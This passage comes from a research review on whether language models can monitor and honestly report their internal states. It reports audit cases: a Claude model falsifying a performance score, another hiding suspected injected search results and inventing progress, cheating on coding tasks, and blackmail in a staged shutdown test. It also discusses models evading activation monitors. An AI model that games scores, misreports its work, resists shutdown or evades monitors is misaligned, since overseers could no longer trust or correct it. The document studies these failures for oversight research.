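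Within a session, the monkeys regained good control when the new mapping lay inside the manifold, but performance stayed poor when it lay outside. The difference was significant in both animals. When the original mapping returned, performance dropped briefly after an inside mapping, as it would if the monkey had to unlearn something, but not after an outside mapping. Sadtler and colleagues also checked that the outside mappings didn't require larger changes in individual neurons' responses or lie at a greater angle from the original.

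### Single neurons and longer practice

Learning within a session took hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that monkeys learn mappings inside the manifold through fast adaptation, while mappings outside it need the slower learning behind new skills and could benefit from several days of practice. Learning those outside mappings might require the manifold to expand or turn. The experiment didn't test this because each session began with a new calibration. The monkeys did not get better at learning new mappings during the study.

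Studies of single-neuron control suggest that the limit is not absolute. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite Fetz and Baker (1973) and *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* (Patel and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that animals and people can change the activity of one neuron independently of its neighbours.

This is surprising given the geometry of Sadtler and colleagues' experiment. In a space of 90 units, each unit's axis is the direction in which only that unit's activity changes. On average, 10/90, or about 11%, of such an axis's squared length lies inside a ten-dimensional manifold. A subject could raise one neuron's activity using natural patterns, but these would also change the activity of other neurons. Changing one neuron alone requires a pattern that lies mostly outside the manifold.

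### What people perceive along low-variance dimensions

Other researchers have questioned whether low variance makes a direction inaccessible. In *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) used brain scans of one person looking at thousands of natural scenes. They computed principal components of the responses in part of the visual cortex and, for each component, collected images that produced extreme values. Other people then saw these images next to a random set and judged which set had images that looked more alike.

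Participants detected coherence at better than chance in 18 of the 40 components tested, which ranged from the 1st to the 100th. These 18 were spread across the whole range, even though the first few components held most of the variance. Component 6 grouped human and animal faces, while component 90 mixed categories with no obvious theme, yet people could detect coherence in both. *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information* (Han and Bonner, 2026) reports a later experiment with 80 participants, in which components 10 to 100 were as relevant to people's judgements as components 1 to 10.

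This is evidence against treating variance as the limit on access, but it doesn't concern self-report. The participants looked at pictures, and the scans were of someone else's brain. They may have only noticed similarities between the images, as a reader can between sentences with the same label.

The experiment suggests that the neurofeedback task for language models could be improved by labelling only sentences with extreme projections. Han and colleagues chose images at the ends of each component, while Li, Xiong and colleagues split randomly chosen sentences at the median, so many of the sentences fell close to the boundary. Using only sentences far from the boundary would make the pattern along a late component easier to find. If a model could then report component 128 or 512, its earlier failure would have come partly from the choice of examples.

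### In-context learning changes no weights

Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge a basic flaw in the comparison between monkeys and language models. Over hours or days of practice, the connections between an animal's neurons can change, the biological counterpart of updating a model's weights, but the language models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers propose testing animals given a drug that blocks lasting changes in these connections, and predict that their learning should then show limits more like those of a language model.

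The tasks also differ. Sadtler and colleagues measured control with continuous feedback over hundreds of attempts, while Li, Xiong and colleagues' models had one attempt at control and no feedback on it. Ordinary sentences produce the patterns described by all of the tested components, if only faintly, so whether a late principal component such as 512 lies outside the manifold of a model's natural activity depends on the cutoff one chooses.

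None of the training studies trained a model to report its projections on principal components, so they don't fill this gap. Fine-tuning could teach a model to do this, but it would also change the activations that the model has to report. One solution would be to freeze every layer up to the one that defines the labels and train only the later layers. The model would then learn to report its existing activations and couldn't change them to make them easier to report.

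Success on the trained components alone would be weak evidence of wider access, because the model's later layers could learn a separate probe for each one. A better test would use components orthogonal to all of those in training, with labelled examples still in the prompt so that the model could identify the new axis. If training on 100 components made the model better at reporting the next 100, and a second model trained on the same text and labels did not improve as much, then training would have widened the first model's access to its own activations.

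## What a narrow reach means for trusting self-reports

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel routes. One estimates the sum at about 92, while another uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When a user asked how it got this answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers checked that the model had used the same parallel routes in this conversation. Its explanation is roughly right about 6 and 9, but the routes they describe don't include carrying a 1.

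### How a false account can be fluent

A limit on monitoring would produce this kind of answer. If the model's later layers can't detect the estimate of 92, the estimate can't affect how the model replies to the user's question after writing "95". The model instead writes what usually follows such a question in its training text. The reply is fluent because the model has learned how people explain addition, and giving such an explanation requires no access to its own computation.

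But a model with full access could give the same reply. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to add through one process and learns to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data. The model might also take the question as a request to justify its answer, in which case the schoolbook method is a good response.

Lack of access is a less likely explanation for a second case from the same research. The model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. It worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then wrote out its steps as if it had calculated that value. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. The user's suggestion was in the prompt and easy to put into words, so the model could presumably have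 mentioned it.

Researchers could test whether a model's explanation depends on the method it used by changing the method and keeping the answer the same. For example, they could suppress the route that estimates the size of the sum, supply "95" as the answer, and ask for an explanation. If the explanation never changed, it would not depend on that route. That result wouldn't show whether the model lacks access to the route or has access but doesn't use it.

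### States a model can't report, doesn't mention or misreports

A state is inaccessible if it affects what a model does but no question or prompt leads the model to report it correctly. It is unmentioned if the model could report it but doesn't. It is misreported if the model makes a false claim about it. In the addition example, the model misreports its state, and one possible cause is that the state is inaccessible.

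A self-report can omit a state because the model can't monitor it or because the model doesn't mention it, and it can also misreport a state. A small metacognitive space would directly explain only the states the model can't monitor. The other two failures can occur even in a model that can monitor every direction. A better question may bring out a state the model didn't mention, but if the model can't monitor the state, an overseer has to read the activations. To detect a misreport, the overseer needs an independent measure of the state.

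A model may have access to a state it doesn't mention. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped text at a regular width, the Jacobian lens showed no sign of the character count, yet the model could give the count when asked. An experimenter therefore can't show that a state is inaccessible, even after many failed questions, because a single successful one would show that the model can report it.

### Assessments the model leaves unsaid

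The Jacobian lens is well suited to finding unmentioned states, because it identifies words a model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to transcripts from safety audits of Claude models. In one transcript, auditors asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that held the score. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, the lens showed "realistic", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

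In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's answer omitted these results and described invented progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. The model didn't tell the user about this suspicion.

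The researchers also tested how a model responds when made to argue against its own preference. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then started a new answer for it that picked the option it had rejected. Right after the imposed choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that choice. In those cases, someone who read only the finished answer would misjudge which option the model had preferred. When the researchers instead imposed a factual error or an obviously wrong preference for someone else, the model argued for the error only 3% of the time.

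Recognising a staged test is a less clear example of an unmentioned state. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. But in 71% of runs, the model also said in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for a list of such words, that share fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The method itself causes part of the drop to 3%, since removing these directions makes the words less likely, so the rise in blackmail attempts is better evidence that the recognition mattered.

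The audit examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them, and a word like "fake" could refer to the material the model is handling rather than to its own conduct. It would help to know how often the same words appear when a model does similar work honestly.

Comparisons between trained models partly address this. In one model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests. It showed essentially none in a baseline model. However, the words already appeared after training on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so they may partly reflect those documents and not only the model's intentions.

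### Knowing something and saying it only when asked

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied knowledge that a model has but doesn't mention, using Minerva-7B, an open model trained mostly on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts, such as the capital of France, and put a false version of each into five kinds of prompt. Four kinds asserted the falsehood, for example by citing an invented source, and then asked for the truth. The fifth took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

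The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt presupposed them, but only one to four when the prompt asserted them. In 25 of the model's 29 errors, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer among its top ten words in at least one of the later middle layers. Removing the direction for the false answer corrected 11 of these 25 errors, while removing a random direction corrected none.

The title's claim that the model speaks up only when asked is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking. Davide and Collovà write that the question is identical in all five kinds of prompt, but in their example the question in the presupposing prompt is about population. The prompts therefore differ both in how they introduce the falsehood and in whether the question is about the fact.

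The lens result is also ambiguous. A prompt that mentions the capital of France would tend to activate "Paris" in any model that has learned some geography. That activation shows that the model associates Paris with France, but not that it has detected the contradiction. To show detection, researchers would need to find a signal that appears when the premise is false but not when it is true.

Davide and Collovà used a linear probe to distinguish true from false premises, with up to 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers. The signal it detected may therefore play no part in the model's answers. They call such models hypocritical, which assumes that the model could have used the information but withheld it, and a probe can't establish that.

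The study shows how much a model can leave out when asked a general question. A user who asks "Is there anything wrong with my plan?" may get a warning that they wouldn't have gotten by asking the model to carry out the plan. But the study covers only facts about the world, in one model, so it can't show how often models leave their internal states unmentioned.

### What silence is worth

A simple calculation shows how these failures should affect an overseer's beliefs. The numbers are made up. Suppose a hidden influence, such as a hint that the model has used, is present in 30% of its answers. When asked, the model reports the influence 20% of the time if it is present, and claims one 2% of the time if it is absent. With prior probability p, reporting rate s and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives

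P(present | "yes") = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

P(present | "no") = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A "yes" raises the probability that the influence is present from 0.3 to about 0.81, while a "no" lowers it only to about 0.26. The "yes" is informative because the model says it ten times as often when the influence is present as when it is absent. The model says "no" in 80% of cases with the influence and 98% of cases without it, so a "no" is only weak evidence that the influence is absent. The table shows what happens as the model reports a larger share of influences.

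| Share of influences reported | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Better reporting mostly makes denials more informative. The model would have to report about 60% of influences for a "no" to halve the overseer's original estimate.

A similar calculation can be done with the rates Macar and colleagues measured for Gemma. Removing the direction that controls refusals raised detection of the weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. If 30% of trials contained an injection, a "no" would lower the probability of an injection from 0.30 to 0.28 before the removal and to 0.14 after it. A "yes" would be almost conclusive before the removal, but would raise the probability only to 0.79 after it.

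When an overseer asks more than once, it matters why the reporting rate is low. Suppose the model can report every influence but mentions each one only 20% of the time, independently for each question. Ten denials in a row would lower the probability that an influence is present from 0.3 to about 0.05. Now suppose the model always reports the 18% of influences within its reach and says "yes" to the rest only at the false-alarm rate. Its overall reporting rate is still 20%, and the first denial still lowers the probability to 0.26. But nine more denials leave it there, because the first has already ruled out every influence the model could report.

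Repeating a question therefore helps when a model is reticent, but not when it lacks access to what the question is about. Real answers are not independent, since a model that has learned to deny something may deny it however the question is worded. Ten denials therefore give an overseer less evidence than the first calculation suggests.

These reporting rates measure the share of influences a model reports, which can't be calculated from the number of dimensions it can report. A model that can report 40 of 4,096 directions covers about 1% of the dimensions, but its reporting rate could be high if most of the influences an overseer asks about lie along those 40 directions, or zero if none do.

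### Whether models could evade a monitor

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's account can monitor its activations instead, but this is less reliable if the model can shift those activations. Li, Xiong and colleagues consider their results on control a reason for concern, and suggest that monitors rely on the directions models control least. *In-Context Neurofeedback* concludes that current models may be less able to conceal information in their activations than the earlier work implied. Aoki and colleagues base this on the weak and inconsistent effects they found when the model had to repeat a fixed sentence and the prompt didn't reveal the target.

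The two groups tested different threats. A model trying to evade a monitor could usually choose its own words, and might well guess that the monitor looks for something like deception. Li, Xiong and colleagues' experiments are closer to that situation, but their models only had to shift a score. To evade a monitor, a model would have to keep the score low while still doing what the monitor is meant to catch, which neither study tested.

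Aoki and colleagues say that success on their task would be an early warning, but would not alone prove a risk in realistic settings. Their results are a reason to doubt that current models have strong, general control over hidden targets. But a model could fail the task and still have the ability, so the results are a poor reason to leave a monitor untested.

Choosing directions that the model can't control also has a drawback, because the monitor needs directions that carry information about unsafe behaviour. If a model deliberates mainly with content that it can report and shift, the monitor may miss the deliberation. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to catch every dangerous plan. A well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, and a plan whose main concept has no single-word name might not show up clearly in it.

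Suppressing a concept on request also seems difficult. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about one of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence, the concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial. The word "damn" also reached the top five in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. It never did so when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but the instruction itself could have triggered the word.

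### Why few dimensions doesn't mean worthless reports

Self-reports from a model with a small metacognitive space can still be useful if they cover the part of the computation that determines the behaviour in question. The experiments that swapped or suppressed J-space content suggest that deliberate reasoning depends heavily on the content a model can put into words, even though this content makes up a small part of its activations.

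A training experiment supports this link. Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 partly finished tasks and added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, for example on what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained it only on the text of reflections based on Anthropic's published principles, then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had planted a fake software bug after failing to find a real one, and then take over from it. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25.

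So training the model to say certain things in reply to one question changed its behavior even when nobody asked that question, and the change depended on directions that the lens associates with words. In a second test, where the model was instructed to deceive users, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement. Neither test measured whether the reflections accurately described the model's reasoning. A model could learn to act on the principles it recites and still give a false account of why it acted.

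A report that draws on the J-space is not necessarily accurate, either. The researchers suppressed the most active J-space content in the early middle layers while three Claude models described their stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently but used far less language about feeling and experience. The same thing happened when they described another person's experience, such as that of someone opening a letter after years of silence. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so the result gives no particular reason to believe what a model writes about its own experience.
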